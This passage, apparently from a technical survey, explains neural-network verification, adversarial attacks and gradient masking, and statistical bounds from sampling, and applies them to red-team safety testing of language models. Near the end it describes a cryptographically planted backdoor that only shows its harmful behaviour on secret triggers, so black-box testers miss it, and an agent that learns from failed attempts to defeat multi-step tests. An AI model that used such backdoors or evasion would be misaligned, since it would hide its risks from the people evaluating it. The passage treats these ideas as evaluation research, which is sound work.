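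Branch and bound reaches the same answer by splitting on whether a ReLU is active. If the first ReLU is inactive, the second is at most 2. If the first is active, the verifier must also split on the second, and the output is either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, neither of which exceeds 2. This takes two splits instead of one extra inequality. Modern verifiers combine the two approaches. MN-BaB uses multi-neuron constraints inside branch and bound, and α,β-CROWN combines tuned slopes, neuron splits and cutting planes on a GPU.

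### Exact measurement

For some networks, this extra work closes the gap completely. Tjeng and colleagues write the verification problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, they add a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These inequalities force y = 0 when a = 0 and y = z when a = 1, so they describe the ReLU exactly. If a can also take values between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle. A solver starts with this relaxed version and then branches on the values of a, which amounts to branch and bound on neurons. Tight bounds l and u are important because a ReLU whose input range doesn't include zero needs no variable a.

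This gave the first exact adversarial accuracy for an MNIST classifier, which is the share of test digits it labels correctly under every permitted change. The accuracy was 95.62%, and the solver found a harmful change for each of the remaining 4.38% of digits. Earlier, a gradient attack had shown that this error rate was at least about 4.1%, and a relaxation had shown that it was at most about 5.8%. Wong and Kolter had trained the classifier for verification, which keeps the number of undecided ReLUs low. The result is exact for these test digits and this set of changes, but the error rate on new digits can still only be estimated.

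### Why some networks stay hard

No complete verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, showed in the same paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means anyone can check a claimed violation quickly, but a method that always decided quickly whether one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer.

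The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to make every clause true. We write true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron

ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

is then 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output of the network is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat, so a second output adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables, which is zero only if each one is exactly 0 or 1. An input with a first output of 1 and a second output of 0 therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast complete verifier would solve every such puzzle quickly.

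Weng and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that even approximating the smallest harmful change, measured as the sum of the changes to all inputs, is hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. That factor is about 9 for 10,000 neurons. So any bound that is always fast to compute must be loose on some networks.

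These theorems concern the worst network of each size, and actual networks can be much easier to verify. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of 100 puzzles encoded in a similar way, with up to 100 variables each. Half of the puzzles have a solution. In 2025, three verifiers correctly determined whether each puzzle had one. Another verifier, PyRAT, found solutions to all 50 solvable puzzles but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable.

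The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network computes its function. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its neurons can change sign. The output stays the same for every input, so M doesn't change, but the network becomes harder to verify. In 2025 the best verifier settled 77.7% of the questions in a benchmark that mixes rewritten networks with their originals.

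### What current verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP is the best public evidence of what these methods can do. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. There were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and all tools ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds computed on GPUs within branch and bound. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 questions, and the other 124 all concern image classifiers.

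The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on three benchmarks. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The other two benchmarks test image classifiers. One uses a residual network trained on TinyImageNet, and the other uses two small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Time limit per question | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
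|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |

ACAS Xu shows how much the methods have improved. The original verification runs took from seconds to days per question, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 questions, taking no more than two minutes on each question.

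The designers of the TinyImageNet benchmark had filtered out pictures that plain CROWN could verify, so the 137 proofs show what additional computation achieves in at most 100 seconds per picture. They also suggest that much of the gap Salman and colleagues observed came from the relaxation rather than from weak attacks. The leading tools differed mainly in how many pictures they could prove safe. NeuralSAT and PyRAT, the next two after α,β-CROWN, found nearly as many violations, with 37 and 35, but proved only 116 and 68 pictures safe.

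The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are tiny, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the questions about them open. The designers of those questions had filtered out the easy ones, and attention layers are harder to relax than ReLUs. But α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these questions allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the neurons' activations can barely change.

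α,β-CROWN came first again in the 2026 competition, which had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. According to Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck came second among the 13 tools, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, came ninth. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and reports "unknown" if these don't settle the question. Because it doesn't branch, it serves as a baseline for what branching adds.

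Larger time limits still leave some questions unanswered, even for networks trained for verification. Konstantin Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six such classifiers, and it ran out of time on 2,994 (about 5%). On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, it proved 66.04% of the test pictures safe for one network and timed out on 6.58%, so the true share of safe pictures is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of that network, it proved 60.28% safe and timed out on 14.33%, which puts the true share between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network may therefore be more robust despite its lower certified score.

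Running a different verifier can help more than giving the same one extra time. König ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, which took about 1 GPU-year and 16 CPU-years. At least one of the three GPU-based verifiers settled 2,364 of the 2,500 questions about CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, but all three settled only 1,048 of them. Sound results are easy to combine, since the smallest of several sound upper bounds is itself sound, and a witness from any tool is valid.

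## What do a found failure and a failed search prove?

Verifiers usually search for a witness before attempting a proof, because searching takes much less computation. In experiments for *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), α,β-CROWN began this way on four benchmarks of image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. The opening search found a witness for every question known to have one, so branch and bound added only proofs. That is a good record for a method that takes so little computation, although there could still be violations in the questions that the verifier never settled.

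### Climbing the gradient

The most common search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs when the aim is a high score. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe the standard form. For an image classifier, it goes through these steps:

1. Start at the original picture or at a random permitted change of it.
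2. Compute the gradient of the score, which gives the direction in which to move each pixel to raise the score.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step η in that direction.
4. Put any pixel that has left its permitted range back at the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Run the network on the new picture, keep it if it has the highest score so far, and return to step 2.

In one line, with P for the projection and s for the score,

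xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign ∇s(xₖ)).

The score of any allowed input that the search returns is a sound lower bound L, even if the gradient is wrong, the step is badly chosen and the starting point is unlucky.

On the plain toy network, a search that starts at x = 0.05 with η = 0.1 visits 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. The next step would take it to 1.05, so the projection puts it at 1, where the output is 1. This gives L = 1. Linear relaxation gave U = 1, so the two bounds together prove that M = 1.

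On the spiked network, the same search visits the same points and again returns L = 1, although M is 2.3, because its step from 0.25 to 0.35 skips the spike. The output exceeds the threshold of 1.5 only on a strip 0.8 millionths wide. To be sure of landing there, a search needs steps no larger than that, which means more than 300,000 steps from x = 0.05. About 85% of random starting points are below zero or to the right of the spike, where smaller steps don't help because the gradient leads away from the spike.

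### Accuracy as a pair of numbers

A search and a verifier together bound a network's robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures it labels correctly under every permitted change. If neither settles a picture, the upper bound (accuracy under attack) counts it as safe and the lower bound (verified accuracy) counts it as unsafe. For the AD-CERT network on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the upper bound was 36.69% and the lower bound was 35.84%.

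A better attack lowers the upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network for verification and proved that at least 93.32% of test digits withstand every change of up to 0.3 per pixel. Their own attacks left 96.38% correctly classified. Croce and Hein attacked the network again and lowered that figure to 93.96%, which reduced the gap between the proven lower limit and the upper limit from about 3 percentage points to 0.64.

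A better verifier raises the lower limit. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), which tightens bound propagation with ideas from semidefinite programming, gives an upper limit of 84% for an MNIST network called ConvLarge. β-CROWN verified 0% of the pictures at about five minutes each, while SDP-CROWN verified 79.5% at about a minute and a half each. This narrowed the range between the limits from 0–84%, which is too wide to tell us much about the network, to 79.5–84%.

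The two limits must also be measured on the same test pictures. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) gives an upper limit of 62% for a CIFAR-10 network on its own selection of pictures, while an earlier paper gives 65% for the same network on a slightly easier selection. Pairing one paper's attack result with another's verified share can therefore give a misleading range.

Some papers measure the distance to the nearest harmful input instead of a score, which reverses the two roles. As Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Et Tu Certifications*, a certificate is then a lower bound on the distance and a successful attack is an upper bound. They also used certificates to improve the attack. Suppose we want to know how far x must move from 0 before the output of the plain toy network exceeds 0.5. The true distance is 0.5. A search that lands on 0.8 shows that it is at most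 0.8. The output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, according to the loose Lipschitz bound, so every point closer to 0.8 than

(0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15

also exceeds 0.5. The search can move back almost to 0.65 without losing its violation, then repeat the calculation there. On image classifiers, Cullen and colleagues found the smallest harmful change 74% more often than comparable attacks did, and their median change was more than 10% smaller.

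### Defences that hid the gradient

A search can also fail because the gradient gives it no useful direction. This is called gradient masking, and it made several published defences look much stronger than they were. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker who knows the whole network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

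One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A very small change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its designers built a special attack for it, which left a network without adversarial training at 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but replaced each jump with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. The replacement gradient belongs to a different function, but the result holds because the real network mislabels the pictures that the search found.

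The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against a weak attack, which did not prepare the network for a stronger one.

Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they described an attack on a larger set of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% by averaging the gradient over many random choices.

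Masking can also happen by accident. Many attacks try to increase the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probabilities the network assigns to the classes. If the right class leads by 200 in raw score, the others get probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. An attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, while their full set of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant made the gradient useful again without changing which class scored highest.

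Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A single large gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the network's internals beats one that has it.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes where the gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

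Any of these signs shows that the search is performing badly, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it is performing well. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case of masking.

### AutoAttack

Part of the problem was that each team chose and tuned the attacks on its own defence. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress slows, each time returning to the best point so far. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients, so masking doesn't hinder it in the same way. A picture counts as safe only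 if all four attacks fail on it.

One of the two PGD versions climbs the cross-entropy loss, and the other a score designed to avoid the rounding problem. When the right class is in front, this score is

−(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest raw scores in order. Raw scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences that use no randomness. For all but one, the accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for 8. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to 0%. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a search that used 180 restarts and far more computation.

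Adversarial training mostly held up. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that Mądry and colleagues claimed for their CIFAR-10 network, though AutoAttack later lowered its accuracy under attack from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack is still in common use, including in De Palma's 2026 work, though Croce and Hein themselves call it a minimum test. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists each network's AutoAttack accuracy and best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It needs both columns because a later attack may find failures that AutoAttack missed.

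A failed search deserves more weight when the same search does well where the answer is known. For the MNIST network by Huan Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack can have missed failures on at most 0.64% of the digits, because a proof covers the rest. This is strong evidence that AutoAttack works well on such networks, but weaker evidence about networks without proofs, since training for verification may also make a network easier to attack thoroughly.

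### Random tests, a search and a certificate on one system

Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, applied all three kinds of measurement to the same simulated system. The system is a neural operator, a network that predicts the solution of a physical equation, and four of its layers run on simulated optical processors. Real processors never match their design exactly. For example, a mask may be slightly out of position or a lens slightly out of focus. The simulation represents these deviations with 32 settings, each with a tolerance, and any combination within the tolerances is an acceptable device. The allowed inputs are therefore devices instead of pictures, and M is the average prediction error of the worst acceptable device.

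Random testing drew 1,000 devices from the tolerance box, and the targeted search combined PGD with several gradient-free methods. For one model of Darcy flow (the flow of a fluid through porous material), the random devices had an average error of 2.03% and a maximum of 3.24%. The targeted search found a device with an error of 5.77%.

In each of the 120 models, which covered four tasks and six training methods, the search found a device with a larger error than any of the 1,000 random devices. That error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest error among the random devices, with a median of 1.63. This comparison kept the random manufacturing errors fixed. When Roy and colleagues redrew them, the device from the search still did worse on average than the worst of 200 random devices in 116 of the 120 models.

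The search had evaluated more devices than the random test, so Roy and colleagues gave random sampling the same budget of 16,256 evaluations on 24 models. The error found by the search was still 1.21 to 2.26 times as high as the error found by random sampling. They then tested one model per task on 100,000 random devices, and the error on the worst device was only 47% to 68% of the error found by the search.

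They offer a rough explanation. Suppose each of D settings adds its own independent contribution to the error, all of equal size. The worst device needs every setting at its harmful end, which random draws almost never produce. The worst device's excess over the average error is then about

√(3D/(2 ln N))

times the excess of the worst of N random devices. For D = 32, this is 3.01 with 200 draws and 2.64 with 1,000, so five times as many draws barely help. The real models aren't this simple, and several had ratios above the formula's.

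A search also has to maximize the kind of error being studied. In a heat-exchanger task, Roy and colleagues took the device with the largest overall error they had found for one model and checked its error in mean pressure. Of the 1,000 random devices, 297 had a mean-pressure error at least as large. A new search targeting mean pressure found an error 2.45 times the largest among the random devices. For 11 heat-exchanger models, no random device had a mean-pressure error above 1%, but the targeted search found one that did.

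The certificate was meant to supply the missing upper bound. It approximates the effect of the settings on each optical mask by a second-order polynomial, bounds everything the polynomial leaves out, and carries those bounds through the network with the layers' norms. Roy and colleagues computed it for two Darcy models on ten test inputs each, first for tiny fractions of the tolerances and then for larger ones. The results for the model above were:

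| Fraction of the full tolerances | Worst error found | Certified bound | Bound divided by worst found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.400% | 2.416% | 1.01 |
| 0.005 | 2.410% | 2.578% | 1.07 |
| 0.01 | 2.424% | 4.915% | 2.03 |
| 0.03 | 2.478% | 315.7% | 127 |
| 0.1 | 2.679% | 13,100% | 4,880 |
| 1 | 6.719% | 4.05 billion % | 602 million |

The worst error in the last row is higher than the earlier 5.77% partly because it uses the worst device for each test input separately, while the 5.77% came from a search for one device that was bad on average.

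Roy and colleagues call this a negative feasibility study because the method can't certify a device at the tolerances that matter. At full tolerances, the worst error for each input, averaged over the ten inputs, lies between 6.719% and 4.05 billion per cent. Only the lower figure, which comes from the search, is useful. The upper bound also assumes exact arithmetic, and a small allowance for rounding raised it from 2.416% to 4.122% even at a thousandth of the tolerances.

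The experiment can't show how much of the excess comes from the device's real behaviour and how much from slack in the bound. Splitting the box into smaller pieces doesn't solve this problem with this certificate. Covering the box with pieces a hundredth as wide in each of the 32 settings would take 100³² = 10⁶⁴ pieces. Even then, for the one piece of that size that Roy and colleagues tried, the bound was still twice the worst error found.

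## What can random sampling conclude about a worst case?

Random tests and gradient searches both run the model on one input after another, and either may find a witness. When a random test finds nothing, we can draw a conclusion that a failed search doesn't support, because we know the distribution the inputs came from. We can calculate how likely the test would have been to find nothing if violations were common. The conclusion is about the violation probability p under that distribution, and it puts no limit on M.

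### The zero-failure bound

Suppose we draw n inputs independently and none of them violates the property. Each draw avoids a violation with probability 1 − p, so all n avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. We look for the value of p at which its probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is a 95% upper confidence bound on p. If the true p is higher than the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests come out clean, so fewer than 5% lead to a false statement. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean draws give a bound of 2.95%, and a thousand give 0.3%.

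The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to tests with some violations. As Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set it out, the two ends of a 95% interval after k violations in n draws are the solutions of

P(k or fewer violations in n draws, if p is the upper end) = 0.025

P(k or more violations in n draws, if p is the lower end) = 0.025.

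Both probabilities come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of exactly i violations in n draws as C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n draws. The method uses no bell-curve approximation, so it holds even for small samples and rare violations. It splits the 5% risk evenly between the two ends, so a run with no violations gives an upper end of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. Someone who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% at that end, which again gives about 3/n.

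### The largest of 59 samples

A similar calculation works for the scores themselves. Let q be the 95th percentile of the score, so that 95% of draws score below q. The probability that all n draws score below q is 0.95^n, which is 5.1% for n = 58 and 4.8% for n = 59. The largest of 59 samples is therefore at or above the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. The statistician Samuel Wilks published tolerance limits of this kind in 1941.

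Wilks's result bounds a percentile, not the maximum. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the 95th percentile of the plain toy network's score is 0.95. The spiked network's is almost the same, although its maximum, M, is 2.3 instead of 1. For both networks, the largest score in 59 samples will probably be a little under 1.

The 99th percentile needs 299 samples, and the 99.9th needs 2,995. No number of samples is enough for the maximum, because the 0.95 in the formula becomes 1, and 1^n never falls to 5%.

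Roy and colleagues sampled 1,000 random optical processors. The results support the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of devices from the same distribution have an error above 3.24%. The targeted search found a device with an error of 5.77%, which is consistent with this conclusion because it doesn't limit how large the errors in that 0.3% can be.

### Sampling the spiked network

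The strip on which the spiked network violates the threshold is 0.8 millionths wide, and the whole range has length 2, so under uniform sampling

p = 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ / 2 = 4 × 10⁻⁷.

Ten thousand uniform samples all miss the strip with probability (1 − 4 × 10⁻⁷)^10,000, or 99.6%. The tester then reports with 95% confidence that p is below 3 × 10⁻⁴. This statement is correct, since the true value of p is about 750 times smaller than that bound, but the property is still false.

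In the other 0.4% of cases, a sample lands in the strip and the tester has a witness, which proves the violation. But one violation in 10,000 draws gives a 95% interval for p from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the true value lies below it. The confidence level allows for such errors.

Sampling needs about 3/p, or 7.5 million, samples for a 95% chance of at least one hit. Branch and bound with linear bounds found a violating input after 20 halvings. If the spike were a thousand times narrower, M would still be 2.3, but branch and bound would need about ten more halvings, while sampling would need 7.5 billion samples. For any sample size chosen in advance, some network has a spike too narrow for the samples to find, so sampling can't give an upper bound on M without an assumption about the network. Rare-event methods, which steer samples towards failures, can reduce the number of samples but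 also depend on how the network behaves near a failure.

If x is instead uniform between 0.29 and 0.31, p rises a hundredfold to 4 × 10⁻⁵, and p is 1 if an attacker always enters 0.3.

### More samples and early looks

The estimate k/n has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many samples. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same 1/√n rate for the width of a confidence interval on a benchmark score. For rare violations, the error has to be small compared with p. Measuring the spiked network's p to within about 10% would take 100/p samples, or 250 million. The zero-failure bound shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, but only while no violations have been found.

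A confidence bound can move either way, unlike U in branch and bound. After 520 clean draws, the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, and a violation on the next draw raises it to 0.91%. Nazeri and colleagues sampled a language model's answers to one prompt at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are). At 0.7, no harmful answer appeared, and the lower end of the interval stayed at zero. At 1.0, four harmful answers appeared, and the bounds jumped.

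These bounds also assume that the tester fixes n in advance. Suppose a model's harm rate is exactly 1%, and a tester wants to claim with 95% confidence that it is lower. The tester can make the claim after a clean run of 299 prompts, which has a 4.95% chance of happening. Now suppose the tester carries on after a failure, and makes the claim if there is at most one failure in 473 prompts, two in 628 or three in 773. Each of these results would justify the claim if the tester had planned only that test, but having all four chances raises the probability of a false claim to 10.7%. With no limit on further attempts, the tester would eventually make the false claim with probability 1. Frequent checks don't raise the probability of a false claim if the first failure ends the test, because only a clean run can then lead to a claim.

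A confidence sequence keeps the guarantee valid even if the tester stops at any time, for any reason. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value at once. A simple way to build one is to divide the 5% risk among the looks, giving the jth look 5%/(j(j + 1)). The shares are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 5%. If the first look comes after 520 clean prompts, the bound is 0.71% instead of 0.57%. If the second comes after 1,040, it is 0.46% instead of 0.29%.

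Researchers have begun to use such sequences on language models. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that samples answers to a prompt until the interval for the violation rate lies entirely above or below the tolerated rate. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) uses a one-sided version, a lower bound that an auditor can update and report after every observation.

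Choosing the best of many estimates causes a similar error. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested claims that a small set of a language model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, carries the answer to a task. Each test replaced a set's outputs with those from another prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. The paper set the required success rate half a percentage point above what the best set could achieve, which made the claim false. A plug-in method, which treats measured rates as the true ones and accepts the claim if any set passes, accepted this false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. A sequential test with a 5% error limit accepted no false claims in 3,600 audits.

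A one-sided bound can also stay valid where the quantity jumps. He and colleagues studied a measure of how strongly the parts of a network depend on each other. For one four-unit network it is 1.13 bits, but it falls to 0.33 bits if a single unit becomes even slightly less reliable. Plug-in estimates there were wrong by 0.80 bits. Lower confidence bounds from 65,536 observations put the value above 0.31 bits in every dataset, which is correct on both sides of the jump. The bound stays valid because it is a much weaker statement than the estimate. These results concern how a network computes, not its worst output.

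### Clean safety tests of language models

AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful requests that researchers use to test whether a language model refuses. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the zero-failure bound puts the harm rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) starts from this bound and examines which safety claims a test of a given size can support. Kaur, the sole author, works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. The paper's main figures are correct.

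The table gives the chance that a model with a given harm rate passes a test with no failures. The first four rows follow Kaur, and the last applies the same formula to the spiked network.

| True rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | below 0.1% | 2,995 |
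| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | below 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |
| 4 in 10 million | 99.98% | 99.9% | 96.1% | 7.5 million |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If a model passes every prompt in a suite of this size, that is good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.

Kaur measures the strength of the evidence by comparing two possible harm rates, one twice the other. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those rates. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can test, a clean run is less than twice as likely at the lower rate once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

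Kaur also claims that a clean run can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. This is true for rates of 1% and 0.5%, but easy to misread. In 520 prompts, we would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. If the lower rate is kept at half the higher, a clean run and a single failure favour different rates, and the clean run is the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Both rates are also above zero, so comparing them can't tell us whether the model is able to produce harmful outputs at all. One reproduced harmful output shows that it is, as Kaur says elsewhere.

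The calculation assumes independent prompts. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274, and the bound roughly doubles to 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation.

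The estimate also depends on what counts as one trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and, according to Kaur, did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but we can't calculate the harm rate per response from the published numbers.

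The oracle, which decides whether an output is harmful, can fail too. If it detects only half of the harmful outputs, a run of 520 prompts with no detections gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on the true rate of harmful outputs, even if the prompts are independent.

A skilled search can provide much more evidence than the same number of fixed prompts. Kaur gives an example in which a red team (people who try to provoke harmful behaviour) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable rather than unsafe by nine. If unsafe models instead respond harmfully to 0.1% of fixed prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%, equally strong evidence requires about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the earlier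 answers. The red team's two success rates must come from tests on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never report these rates.

### From the test to deployment

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, so its results apply to users only if the prompts resemble what users will send. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests from chatbot users. On a standard measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real requests. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur had no large collection of those to compare them with.

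Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large an error this mismatch can cause for a tester who sees only the model's outputs. Srivastava compares two models that behave identically except on a set of trigger inputs, where one behaves badly. A test input is a trigger with probability ε, and a deployment input is a trigger with probability δ. If the bad behaviour raises the average loss on triggers by L, the two models' deployment risks differ by δL.

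All m test inputs miss the triggers with probability (1 − ε)^m. The tester then sees the same outputs from both models and has to give both the same estimate. The two errors add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2. Srivastava's proof gives a lower limit half as large for the worse of the two expected errors:

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

For example, suppose one test input in a million is a trigger, one deployment input in ten is a trigger, and L is 1. After 520 tests, the expected error for one of the models is at least 0.025. More tests barely help until their number approaches a million. But if the tester can sample from deployment traffic, ε equals δ, and the probability that 520 inputs include no triggers is about 10⁻²⁴.

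Srivastava's limit is much weaker for testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. The guaranteed error is then only (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is less than one in four million in the example. The proof places the triggers at random among all inputs, so on average they are as rare in deployment as in testing. The proof therefore doesn't show that a skilled red team would miss a large deployment risk.

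To show that, Srivastava needs a cryptographic construction in which every trigger contains a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tester must also be unable to run the function that checks the code, because running it would be enough to build a trigger. This is a deliberately planted back door, and Srivastava states that the results don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

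Even when testing and deployment match, a low rate per attempt can become a high risk over many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studied this for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Suppose a dangerous task has four steps, and testers start the agent ten times at each step and it never succeeds. A success rate of 8.8% at every step is still compatible with this record at 97.5% confidence, because forty failures would then have a probability of 2.5%.

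If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. Such a run can begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same test record supports the 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

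Both figures assume that the agent never becomes more likely to succeed at a step than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests don't check this. An agent that learns from its failures could break the assumption.

### The older argument about software

Engineers met the same problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system at that limit runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A 95% zero-failure bound at that level would take three times as long.

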